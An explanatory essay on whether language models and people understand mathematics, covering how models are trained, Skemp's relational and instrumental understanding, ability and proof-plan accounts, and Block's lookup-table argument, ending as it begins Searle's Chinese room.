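# Memorised Procedure, Pattern-Matching and the Understanding of Mathematics in People and Machines

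## What is being compared when people and language models do mathematics?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to solve problems and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which now do mathematics at every level from school arithmetic to research. Their success has revived an old philosophical question about what it takes to understand a piece of mathematics, beyond getting it right. A common answer is that people understand mathematics while models only match patterns, meaning that they choose a response because the problem resembles earlier ones. It is not obvious where this line falls, or whether there is one, because people also rely on memorised formulas, drilled habits and code that somebody else wrote.

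### One product, three methods

Someone asked for 98 × 102 might remember that the answer is 9,996. This is recall, which means producing a stored answer or method without working it out again. Someone else might use long multiplication, which is a procedure, a fixed series of steps that gives an answer for every problem of a certain type. The steps give 98 × 2 = 196 and 98 × 100 = 9,800, which add up to 9,996. A third person might notice that 98 and 102 are equally far from 100 and rewrite the product as (100 − 2)(100 + 2). This expands to 10,000 + 200 − 200 − 4, and the middle terms cancel to leave 10,000 − 4 = 9,996.

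A person can use any of these methods, and all of them rely on memory. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, points out that most adults answer 8 + 3 from memory, and that working out 437 × 82 on paper is a long chain of such recalled steps (2 × 7 is 14, write the 4, carry the 1). A pupil who has drilled the difference of squares formula, (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², may likewise apply it on sight without knowing why the middle terms cancel. Even a pupil who can prove the formula has to recognise that 98 × 102 has the right form, which is pattern-matching on structure rather than surface wording.

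Machines can use these methods too. A model whose training text included the line "98 × 102 = 9,996" could reproduce it. A model can also write out the partial products and add them, while a pocket calculator only follows a fixed procedure. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small or older models used such shortcuts, for example turning 98 × 14 into (100 − 2) × 14. On four-digit problems that allowed a shortcut, the models used it in 20 to 39% of responses when simply asked to reason step by step, and in 68 to 86% when asked to rely on number sense and easy calculations. The models were able to use the shortcut but mostly didn't without that prompt, a pattern that arithmetic teachers will recognise from their students.

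So whether an answer came from recall or reasoning is a separate question from whether a person or a machine produced it, and the answer 9,996 alone is not enough to settle either.

### How a language model learns and answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep learning relies on examples, whereas ordinary software relies on hand-written instructions. Language models are built with deep learning, so nobody types the multiplication table into them. A network of simple units passes numbers from layer to layer, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

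In the first stage, pretraining, the task is always the same: given a stretch of text, predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues set it out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training maximises

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is a token, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for all the weights. In words, the weights shift so that whatever really came next in the text gets a higher probability. Suppose the text contains "98 × 102 = 9,996". Storing that one line would raise the probability of 9,996, and so would internal machinery that multiplies. The formula rewards both alike. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) argues that the pressure to predict well can in fact organise a network into something that works like a calculation procedure.

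Once trained, the model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that means stop. Depending on how the model's vocabulary splits numbers, the model may have to produce the leading 9 of 9,996 before the final 6, whereas long multiplication on paper produces the 6 first.

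The difficulty eases when the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. It first writes 98 × 2 = 196 and 98 × 100 = 9,800, then predicts the sum from a text that contains both lines. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare this with a student who fails at a problem mentally and solves it at once with pen and paper. They cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. The comparison has limits, though. A person working on paper uses each line to work out the next, but *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that the soundness of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right.

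After pretraining, developers usually train the model on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. In mathematics, a program can often check the result, so developers can also train the model using those checks. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a manual on this kind of training, contrasts using a program, such as an exact-match check, with using a learned model of human preferences. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, so the model doesn't need a worked solution to copy.

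Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied this to a pretrained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They rewarded correct final answers and a required layout, but did not constrain the reasoning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human entrants. Its responses grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

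It is hard to call this stage imitation in the ordinary sense, but it works on what the model has already learned by imitation. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. Verma calls this the cold-start problem, and concludes that such training sharpens a model's abilities without expanding them. Guo and colleagues are more enthusiastic, but they too attribute much of the potential to the pretrained model.

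In many systems, a program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness wraps the model and runs external tools for it. The model can write a line of code such as "98*102", and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text. The tool does the multiplication, but the model decides when to use it and what to enter, much as an accountant does with a spreadsheet. Comparing a model without tools to an accountant at a desk, or a model with a calculator to a pupil in an exam hall, therefore changes both who is doing the mathematics and what tools they have.

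### The dispute

One side holds that people apply rules while models imitate text. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, describes what models "know" as "only a statistical echo of their training data". On this view, people build a model of the world through perception and bodily experience. A child learns that balloons do not divide by watching one pop, whereas a language model has only the patterns in how the words "balloon" and "divide" are used in text. Similarly, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Kontorovich quotes, feels less inclined to read a machine-written proof carefully because it was generated to be plausible, whereas a human author would have believed it to be true.

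The more careful sceptical position, as Millière and Buckner describe it, is that models succeed on problems sufficiently similar to their training examples and become unreliable on problems that are less similar. Few informed sceptics think that models merely copy. Long multiplication, by contrast, does not depend on similarity to earlier examples, because it works for 98 × 102 for the same reason that it works for any other pair of numbers.

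Mathematics is also less forgiving than most writing, because a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. Kontorovich calculates that a solver who is right 99% of the time at each step would complete 1,000 independent steps without error only about 0.004% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody goes back to fix them, but people do go back, and so did the DeepSeek model. In 2025 several AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, about half of them working entirely in ordinary language.

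The other side holds that people and models both learn patterns from examples, and both borrow methods they did not invent. The psychologist Gary Lupyan and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas make this case in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026). In the studies they cite, nearly all the adults could define an even number correctly, yet people often took numbers like 798 to be odd. If people simply applied the rule "look at the last digit", 798 would be no harder than 800. When asked to pick out triangles, people systematically left out lopsided ones, and some insisted afterwards that those were not really triangles. A calculator, by contrast, does apply rules without regard to content. On this account, people manage rigorous mathematics because numerals, notation and diagrams extend a pattern-matching mind. People inherit these tools, and hardly anyone who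 uses long multiplication could have devised it.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also show how much pattern-matching can do. They replaced most of the content words in passages of English with nonsense and asked models to translate the passages back. In one unpublished text, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair"; the original had "a second chair". This is much more than parroting, but it is weaker evidence about arithmetic, because writing "spare" for "second" hardly matters, whereas answering 9,986 when the correct answer is 9,996 is an error.

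The pocket calculator is a problem for the first side. If applying rules blindly to any content were the mark of understanding, it would understand multiplication better than its owner. Few people believe that, so keeping the contrast requires a further condition, perhaps that the person knows why the rule works or what numbers are for. The second side's 798 example has a weakness too, because a person who calls 798 odd can look again, apply the definition and withdraw the answer. The slip shows that people do not always apply the rule, but not that they lack it. Having a rule to correct oneself by may be what the first side meant.

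### Process, ability and understanding

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether people and models use different inner processes, whether they have different abilities, and whether either difference bears on understanding. A familiar argument combines all three by claiming that a model only predicts tokens, so it cannot really multiply, so it does not understand multiplication. Millière and Buckner call the first step the redescription fallacy, which is to treat the goal that shaped a system in training as a full description of what the trained system does. The first step also leaves out later training towards other goals.

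How models do mathematics internally is a question for experiment, and it is not fully settled. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested 53 models on basic arithmetic and still describes how much they compute and how much they match patterns as an open question. Millière and Rathkopf argue that even if the models' processes turn out to be quite unlike ours, that alone would prove nothing about their ability. A model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if no human adds that way, whereas one that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be, because it could not answer a sum missing from the table.

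The lookup table also shows how ability can be evidence about process. A table of every product of two numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, which a computer can easily store. A table for numbers of up to fifty digits would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a person or machine that reliably multiplies fifty-digit numbers is not looking up the answers.

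Mathematical ability has several parts, and it is possible to be good at one and poor at another. The models that Zhuang and colleagues tested could carry out shortcuts far better than they could judge where one was available. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered that a quick mental method would help on every problem it saw, including all those that the researchers had designed to have none. Not every such answer is a mistake, since one published example of a problem without a shortcut is 47 × 40, which many people would do in their heads as 47 × 4 with a zero on the end. But the models also struggled to invent suitable problems, and only 2 to 24% of their attempts passed every check. A pupil with the same strengths and weaknesses would get good marks on a worksheet, but a good teacher would still be concerned.

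Whether any of this counts for or against understanding depends on what understanding is. If understanding is a matter of what someone can do with the mathematics, a hidden difference in process matters only where it affects ability. If it requires something more, such as a conscious grasp of why the method works, equal ability does not settle the question. People also differ from one another in process. One pupil might work out 98 × 102 by column multiplication and another by the difference of squares, and nobody would say that this difference alone shows that one of them does not understand it.

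### Kind and degree

A real difference may still be one of degree, where both sides have a feature and one has more of it. In a difference in kind, one side lacks the feature altogether and could not gain it through any amount of improvement along the same scale. Error rates and the range of problems a solver can handle differ by degree.

A better candidate for a difference in kind is a distinction drawn by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which Millière and Buckner apply to language models. Some computations are specific to their content. The step from "8 + 3" to "11", for example, is correct only because of those particular numbers. Other computations run the same way whatever the content, as carrying does in long multiplication. But people use both kinds, and the two interfere with each other. People accept an invalid argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, and Millière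 and Buckner cite experiments in which language models showed the same bias. People and models might therefore differ only in how much they use each kind.

Buzzard's complaint is harder to treat as a matter of degree. If the problem with a machine's proof is that the machine did not believe it, a lower error rate does not help. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and Millière and Buckner record views that range from calling such talk a category error to taking it literally. But if models lack beliefs, the complaint would apply equally to a model's 9,996 and to its proof of a new theorem, because it does not depend on how hard the mathematics is.

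## What does it mean to understand mathematics?

Skemp argued in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (1976) that teachers and pupils use the word "understand" in two senses, often without noticing. Relational understanding is "knowing both what to do and why". Instrumental understanding is being able to use a rule without knowing why it works. Skemp took the distinction from the Norwegian educator Stieg Mellin-Olsen, and admitted that until recently he would not have called the instrumental kind understanding at all.

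Many pupils, though, would say that they understand a piece of mathematics if they can get the right answers. Skemp imagines a child who has missed a lesson and whose teacher tells him that the area of a rectangle is its length times its breadth. The child says "Oh, I see" and gets the whole exercise right. If somebody then told him that he didn't really understand, he would point to his answers, and he would be correct in his own sense of "understand".

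### Rules without reasons

Skemp takes an example from Peter Burney, a student teacher who suspected that his class did not really understand area. Burney asked them for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, and they answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they said that area is always in square centimetres. (The right answer is 27,432 square centimetres, since 15 yards is 1,371.6 centimetres.) The pupils knew the formula but not why it works. Multiplying the sides counts the unit squares that fill the rectangle, so both sides must be in the same unit. A teacher could add a rule about converting units first, but Skemp's complaint is that instrumental learning needs more and more such rules.

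Another boy had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and then putting a point back to give the answer as many decimal places as the original numbers had in total. For 4.8 × 0.6, this gives 48 × 6 = 288 and then the correct answer, 2.88. He used the same method for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, got 48 ÷ 6 = 8, restored two decimal places and answered 0.08 instead of 8. Dropping the points makes each number ten times larger, so a product comes out a hundred times too large and the decimal places must be restored, but in a division the two factors of ten cancel. Skemp saw the mistake as extrapolation from what the boy knew rather than stupidity, and the two problems do look alike.

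Skemp also gave arguments for teaching rules without reasons. The rule for dividing by a fraction, "turn it upside down and multiply", is far easier to learn than the reason it works. Children also get right answers sooner, which matters for those who have lost confidence. And because a rule involves less knowledge, it is often faster and more reliable, so "even relational mathematicians often use instrumental thinking". If experts apply rules without thinking about the reasons, then seeing a person or a machine do the same is poor evidence that they don't know the reasons. The expert differs from the boy in what she can do when the rule no longer applies.

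Skemp thought relational understanding was better in the long run because it adapts to new tasks and is easier to remember. A pupil who sees how triangles, parallelograms and trapeziums relate to rectangles can remember one connected idea instead of four formulas. He compared the two kinds of learning to two ways of knowing a town. A newcomer might memorise a few routes, such as the one from his lodgings to the office, and be lost after one wrong turn. Someone with a mental map can work out a route between any two places on it and recover from mistakes. An observer couldn't tell which kind of knowledge either person had just by watching them walk to the office.

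This comparison could mean that understanding is the map itself, something in the head that the bystander can't see. Or it could mean that understanding is the ability to find one's way around, and the map is just how people happen to do it.

### Understanding as a bundle of abilities

The logician Jeremy Avigad takes the second view in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), arguing that to understand mathematics is to have the abilities that let one reason successfully with it. Take the concept of a group, which is a set of things that combine according to certain rules, such as the symmetries of a triangle, where one symmetry followed by another is always a symmetry too. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand groups will probably say that the student can state the definition, recognise examples, tell different types apart and apply the theorems. Which abilities count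 depends on the context, and an expert needs more of them than a beginner. Avigad accepts that this makes the notion of understanding vague, because ordinary talk about concepts is vague in the same way.

He also holds that a theory of understanding can ignore what implements the abilities, whether that is a brain, a symbolic algorithm, a neural network or a community of mathematicians. On this view, being made of weights rather than neurons counts neither for nor against a language model's understanding of mathematics.

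For Avigad, understanding takes more than producing right answers. He describes abilities as depending on other abilities, as when adding long numbers requires adding single digits and keeping track of place value. He says his proposal is closer to accounts of the mental representations behind behaviour than to a list of outward performances. So he cares how the reasoning is organised but not what carries it out.

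His main example is a theorem about sums of two squares. The Greek mathematician Diophantus noted that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if x and y are each a sum of two integer squares, so is xy. To prove this by school algebra, write x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then

xy = (a² + b²)(c² + d²)

= a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

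= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, this gives 65 = 4² + 7². The proof is correct, but the third line subtracts 2abcd and adds it back for no apparent reason except that it works.

The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is the product of a + bi and its conjugate, a − bi. By the difference of squares formula, which we also used for 98 × 102, the norm is a² − (bi)² = a² + b². So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers.

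Now, −i is also a square root of −1, and ordinary arithmetic has no way to tell i and −i apart. Anyone who swaps them throughout a correct calculation gets another correct calculation. It follows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. Writing α* for the conjugate of α and N(α) for its norm,

N(αβ) = (αβ)(α*β*) = (αα*)(ββ*) = N(α)N(β)

If x is the norm of α and y is the norm of β, then xy is the norm of αβ, so xy is a sum of two squares.

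The second proof adds no certainty, since the algebra had already established the theorem, but it shows where the odd expressions came from. Multiplying gives (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and the two squares in the theorem are the squares of the real and imaginary parts of this product. The proof also explains Diophantus's two answers. Both 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i have norm 13, so 2 + i can be multiplied by either, giving 4 + 7i or 8 − i. With a square root of −2 in place of i, the same argument proves that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

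On the ability account, the extra understanding is the ability to do these further things. A better proof makes these abilities easier to acquire, but a student could still memorise the Gaussian proof and recite it with no idea why swapping i for −i is harmless.

### Grasping connections and reasons

Many philosophers prefer to describe understanding as grasping how things fit together. *The Mark of Understanding* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2021) compares several versions of this view. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that a person who understands grasps how pieces of information cohere. Stephen Grimm holds that they grasp how one thing depends on another, and so can typically answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Alison Hills, writing about understanding why something is so, says that a person who grasps the relationship between a fact and its reason has that relationship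 under control and can manipulate it.

These accounts explain why being able to give a correct reason is not always enough for understanding. Suppose the boy's teacher tells him that 4.8 ÷ 0.6 is 8 because the tens cancel. He believes her and can repeat the reason. If he has no idea what to do with 0.48 ÷ 0.6, he knows why the first answer is 8 only in the sense that he has been told the reason.

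Questions about what would be different are a little awkward in mathematics, since 5 × 13 could not have been anything but 65, but one can vary a theorem's assumptions. The theorem about sums of two squares, for example, does not hold for sums of three. Both 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. Someone who sees that the Gaussian proof relies on numbers with two parts will at least not assume that it extends to three.

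On these views, how much the inner process matters depends on what "grasping" means. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove object that "grasping" is a metaphor, and that philosophers who explain it usually end up describing abilities. That seems true of Grimm and Hills. Kvanvig calls grasping internal, which leaves room for an inner requirement, but he doesn't say what grasping involves. Hills leans towards the view that abilities are part of understanding, but leaves open whether they instead rest on something deeper.

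There is also disagreement about what kind of abilities these are. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that giving explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are ordinary cognitive abilities of the kind involved in knowing facts, rather than practical know-how. If so, understanding why is closer to ordinary knowledge than the word "skill" suggests, but it still requires these abilities.

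Defining understanding as having a good explanation is circular if explanation is also defined in terms of understanding, as it is by some philosophers. *Mathematical Explanation and Understanding*, for example, defines a piece of mathematics as explanatory if and only if it produces the right type of understanding. It also criticises a rival view, due to Matthew Inglis and Juan-Pablo Mejía-Ramos, that identifies explanatory understanding with having detailed cognitive schemas, which are organised structures of knowledge in the mind. On their view, inner organisation matters directly because understanding consists of it.

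### Seeing the plan behind a proof

In 1908 the mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Until they know, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". The sudden appearance of 2abcd in the algebraic proof is a fair example.

In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) turn this observation into a definition: a person understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct its plan. The plan is a tree of goals. Its root is the goal of proving the theorem, which branches into smaller goals until each branch ends in a single inference. The reader has to work out the shape of the tree and find, by her own reasoning, why each goal breaks up the way it does.

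A simple case is the proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2), so it is even in both cases. Anyone who can expand brackets can verify this proof. On the plan account, understanding it also requires seeing why treating even and odd numbers separately is a sensible way to approach the problem.

Hamami and Morris test the idea on a harder proof, published by James McKay in 1959. The theorem, due to Cauchy, says that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then the number of elements x satisfying xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. Here 1 stands for the element that changes nothing. McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1 and counts them in two ways. Each step is fairly easy to check, but a reader may wonder how anybody thought of those lists.

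The answer is in McKay's introduction, which starts with p = 2. In the multiplication table of a group with an even number of elements, the element 1 appears exactly once in each row, so it appears an even number of times altogether. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the 1s off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs. That leaves an even number of 1s on the diagonal, each marking an element x with x² = 1. With the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, for instance, doing nothing and the three reflections give the four 1s on the diagonal, and the two rotations pair up with each other. McKay's lists generalise these pairs to larger primes. A reader who knows this can see why someone would try the lists, whereas before she could only confirm that they worked.

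This account is stricter than Avigad's about how understanding is reached. Someone who has memorised McKay's plan, including its goals, has not reached its decisions by reasoning, so she has not fully understood the proof. Nothing in the account rules out a machine doing this reasoning, though. Hamami and Morris regard the two accounts as compatible, because theirs describes how a person comes to understand a proof and Avigad's describes the state she ends up in.

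Plans may not cover everything. In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that people associate with understanding a proof, and Hamami and Morris find that their account explains five of them, such as giving an outline and picking out the key points. They attribute two others to checking proofs and the remaining four, including giving natural examples and drawing a relevant diagram, to general mathematical proficiency. Yet most teachers would worry about a student who could reconstruct McKay's plan but could not name a single group.

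On the plan account, a reader can also understand a proof that nobody planned, by treating it as if a rational planner had written it. Hamami and Morris apply this to a short proof by NaturalProver, an early language model for mathematics. So even if Buzzard is right that a machine does not believe its proofs, a human reader can still understand them, whether or not the machine did.

### Are abilities only signs of understanding?

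An obvious objection to the ability account is that it mistakes evidence of understanding for understanding itself. One might say that solving problems is a sign of understanding, as a fever is a sign of infection, and that understanding is the inner state that causes it. John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, is the best-known attempt to show that the ability can exist without the understanding.

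Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that understanding consists in having certain abilities. On their definition, a subject understands something when it has enough of the abilities appropriate to that thing in the context. One of their two main arguments is that nobody can inspect another person's mental states. If understanding were such a state, we would have no idea whether Euclid understood geometry, since we can only go on what he did. The other is that we can only say which mental state is the right one for understanding why √2 is irrational by asking what it enables a person to do. If a superb geometer turned out to have very strange mental imagery, we would widen our idea of suitable imagery and still say that she understood geometry.

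The argument from Euclid is the weaker of the two. Doctors recognised infections by their symptoms long before they could see the bacteria that caused them. The argument about the geometer is better, but it doesn't rule out a role for inner states either. A key's shape counts as right only because it opens the lock, but the shape is still what opens it. Daniel Wilkenfeld similarly defines understanding as having a mental representation that one can modify to draw useful inferences. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove object that the abilities alone then determine who understands. In practice, that makes the two views hard to separate, because anything with the abilities must have some internal organisation that produces them. The views differ on who understands only if one requires a particular kind of organisation, such as a human kind, and that requirement would need its own argument.

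On the ability account, rote learning falls short because it covers so little. A pupil who has learned an answer by rote can't put it in different words, recover from a slip, apply it to a practical problem or spot somebody else's mistake. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove say the same of Skemp's "rules without reasons". An ability also concerns what someone would do in a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise, so a lucky guess doesn't show an ability. A mathematician also keeps her abilities when tape over her mouth stops her from showing them.

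One problem with this reply is that no test can cover the whole range, so a judgement about understanding always goes beyond the answers already seen. Skemp's boy got ten questions right by subtracting the two given angles of a triangle from 180°. He then used the same method for exterior angles and got the next five wrong. A teacher who saw only the first ten answers would have been misled, but might have been able to predict the five mistakes by asking the boy how he was doing it. So even on the ability account, the inner process matters as evidence about untested cases. Skemp thought that talking with the pupil was almost certainly the best way to find out.

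### Does understanding have to be conscious?

Some philosophers think understanding requires more than abilities. Linda Zagzebski, whom Delarivière and Van Kerkhove quote, holds that understanding involves "conscious transparency", meaning that one cannot understand something without understanding that one understands it. On this view, no range of abilities could make up for the absence of an inner life.

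Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think this is too strong. Mathematicians recognise a proof when they see one, but find it notoriously hard to say what a proof is. The mathematician Reuben Hersh joked that professors pass on the "know-how" of proving without the "know what". It would be strange to conclude that mathematicians don't understand proof. Being able to put one's understanding into words is valuable, but on the ability account it is one ability among many, and lacking it only lowers the degree of understanding.

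Feeling that one understands something is also a poor guide to whether one does. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

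This may happen because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone struggling to connect a phone to a speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they only want instructions. Skemp's pupil, who took his correct answers as proof that he understood area, may have made a similar mistake. These experiments concerned everyday devices, so they don't show how large the illusion is for theorems. But if the pattern holds for mathematics, people should be fairly good at judging whether they can do long division, and worse at judging whether they know why it works.

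Even experts can calculate an answer correctly and then explain it wrongly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts that in the 1690s somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton's calculations and answer were correct, but he then gave a faulty verbal explanation. It did not identify why the odds came out as they did, and it would have led to wrong answers on slight variants of the problem.

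Such findings show that people can feel they understand something without understanding it. They don't show that consciousness is unnecessary, since a person might need some awareness of what she understands and still often be wrong about how much. A better test of whether understanding requires consciousness is Skemp's relational mathematician, who divides by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, without thinking about the reasons. She presumably has no sense of grasping anything at that moment, yet she still understands division. Zagzebski's defenders could answer that she would be able to bring the reasons consciously to mind if someone asked. That is a more plausible requirement, but it is partly an ability, and a teacher can test only that part, by asking her for the reasons. No mathematics test can show whether any experience accompanies the answer, whether a person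 or a machine gives it.

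## Does looking up an answer, a rule or a program rule out understanding?

On the ability account, anyone or anything that can do enough with a piece of mathematics understands it. An obvious objection is that a system could do all the right things only by looking them up. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could hold any typed conversation of up to an hour but, he argued, had no intelligence.

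Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anybody might type. His counterexample starts from the fact that a typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. Block imagines a large, clever team writing out every such conversation and storing the list in a machine. To keep the replies consistent, the team might decide to answer as his Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks a random conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

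The machine always gives a sensible reply, so it counts as intelligent on the view Block is attacking. He thinks that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on the process that produces the behaviour.

The list would include conversations about mathematics. A teacher could ask the machine for 98 × 102, ask why the middle terms cancel and then set a harder variation, and somebody would already have written good replies to all of it. So even the questions that Skemp would use to tell a rule from a reason would not reveal that the machine was looking up its replies. This is a serious problem for the ability account if abilities are only a matter of what a system would say. It is less serious for Avigad's version, because he also considers how abilities depend on one another. In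 Block's machine they are independent, since the team could delete its reply about 98 × 102 or its reply about 98 × 2 without affecting the other.

Block does not require a machine to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. Refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He objects only to processes that play back other people's thinking, whether in machines or in people. In one of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are excellent, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. A pupil who copies her neighbour's answers is in the same position, as is someone who memorises replies in a language he doesn't speak.

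Block thinks a machine can have intelligence of its own, rather than merely its programmers' intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to produce it. This matters for language models because nobody wrote their answers to new problems in advance.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows it to be unintelligent. But Block stipulates that the replies are sensible whatever the judge types, so it is hard to find a flaw in them. One possible flaw is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after the team finished the list. Block answers that the team could imitate a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

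### How big would the table be?

A more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is, and such a view has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones.

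A lookup table for arithmetic becomes impossibly large well before the fifty-digit products mentioned earlier. A table of the sums of any two numbers with up to twenty digits needs 10⁴⁰ entries, or about half that if it lists a + b but not b + a. To store even the smaller table, a model with ten trillion weights would have to fit about 5 × 10²⁶ sums into each weight, a single number that usually takes up two bytes or less. A person who read one sum every second for eighty years would read about 2.5 billion sums.

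A partial table doesn't help much either. Even a table with 10²⁰ of the sums would cover only one problem in 10²⁰, so it would almost never contain a problem picked at random.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque uses this kind of counting against arguments like Block's. He imagines a room where someone who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down to twenty levels. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and the last leads to the sum. Levesque agrees that a person who used this book would not be adding. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist, even though the problem fits on one page.

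I think Block and Levesque are both right, because they are answering different questions.

Block asks what intelligence is, and an impossible machine may be enough to refute a definition. But an impossible book doesn't affect what we can conclude from the behaviour of real people and machines, which is Levesque's question. A teacher judging a pupil or a researcher judging a model is asking the same question as Levesque.

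Block points out that amending the definition to exclude systems that rely on an astronomically large table would concede his argument, because the amendment is a condition on the inner process. He also suggests a smaller machine, with a modest list of conversations and tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". Such a machine might do as well as most people in a long test, because they would get bored and distracted.

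This smaller machine is much closer to what sceptics suspect language models of being. But McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that anybody who appeals to a look-up table must mean a complete one, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. The claim that tricks would be enough needs its own argument, and for long addition it is hard to find one. The last digits of two numbers give the last digit of their sum, and their sizes give a rough total, but the digits in the middle depend on carrying. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not literally Block's machine, since they memorise some passages word for word but have limited capacity to do so, and they also produce text that is not in their training data. It takes experiments on a model's internal workings to find out how much of its arithmetic is stored and how much is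 calculated.

### The Chinese room

A book of rules can be short and still cover problems that nobody has listed. John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that following such a book is not enough for understanding either. He was attacking what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but most people would answer that he didn't, and so would the program.

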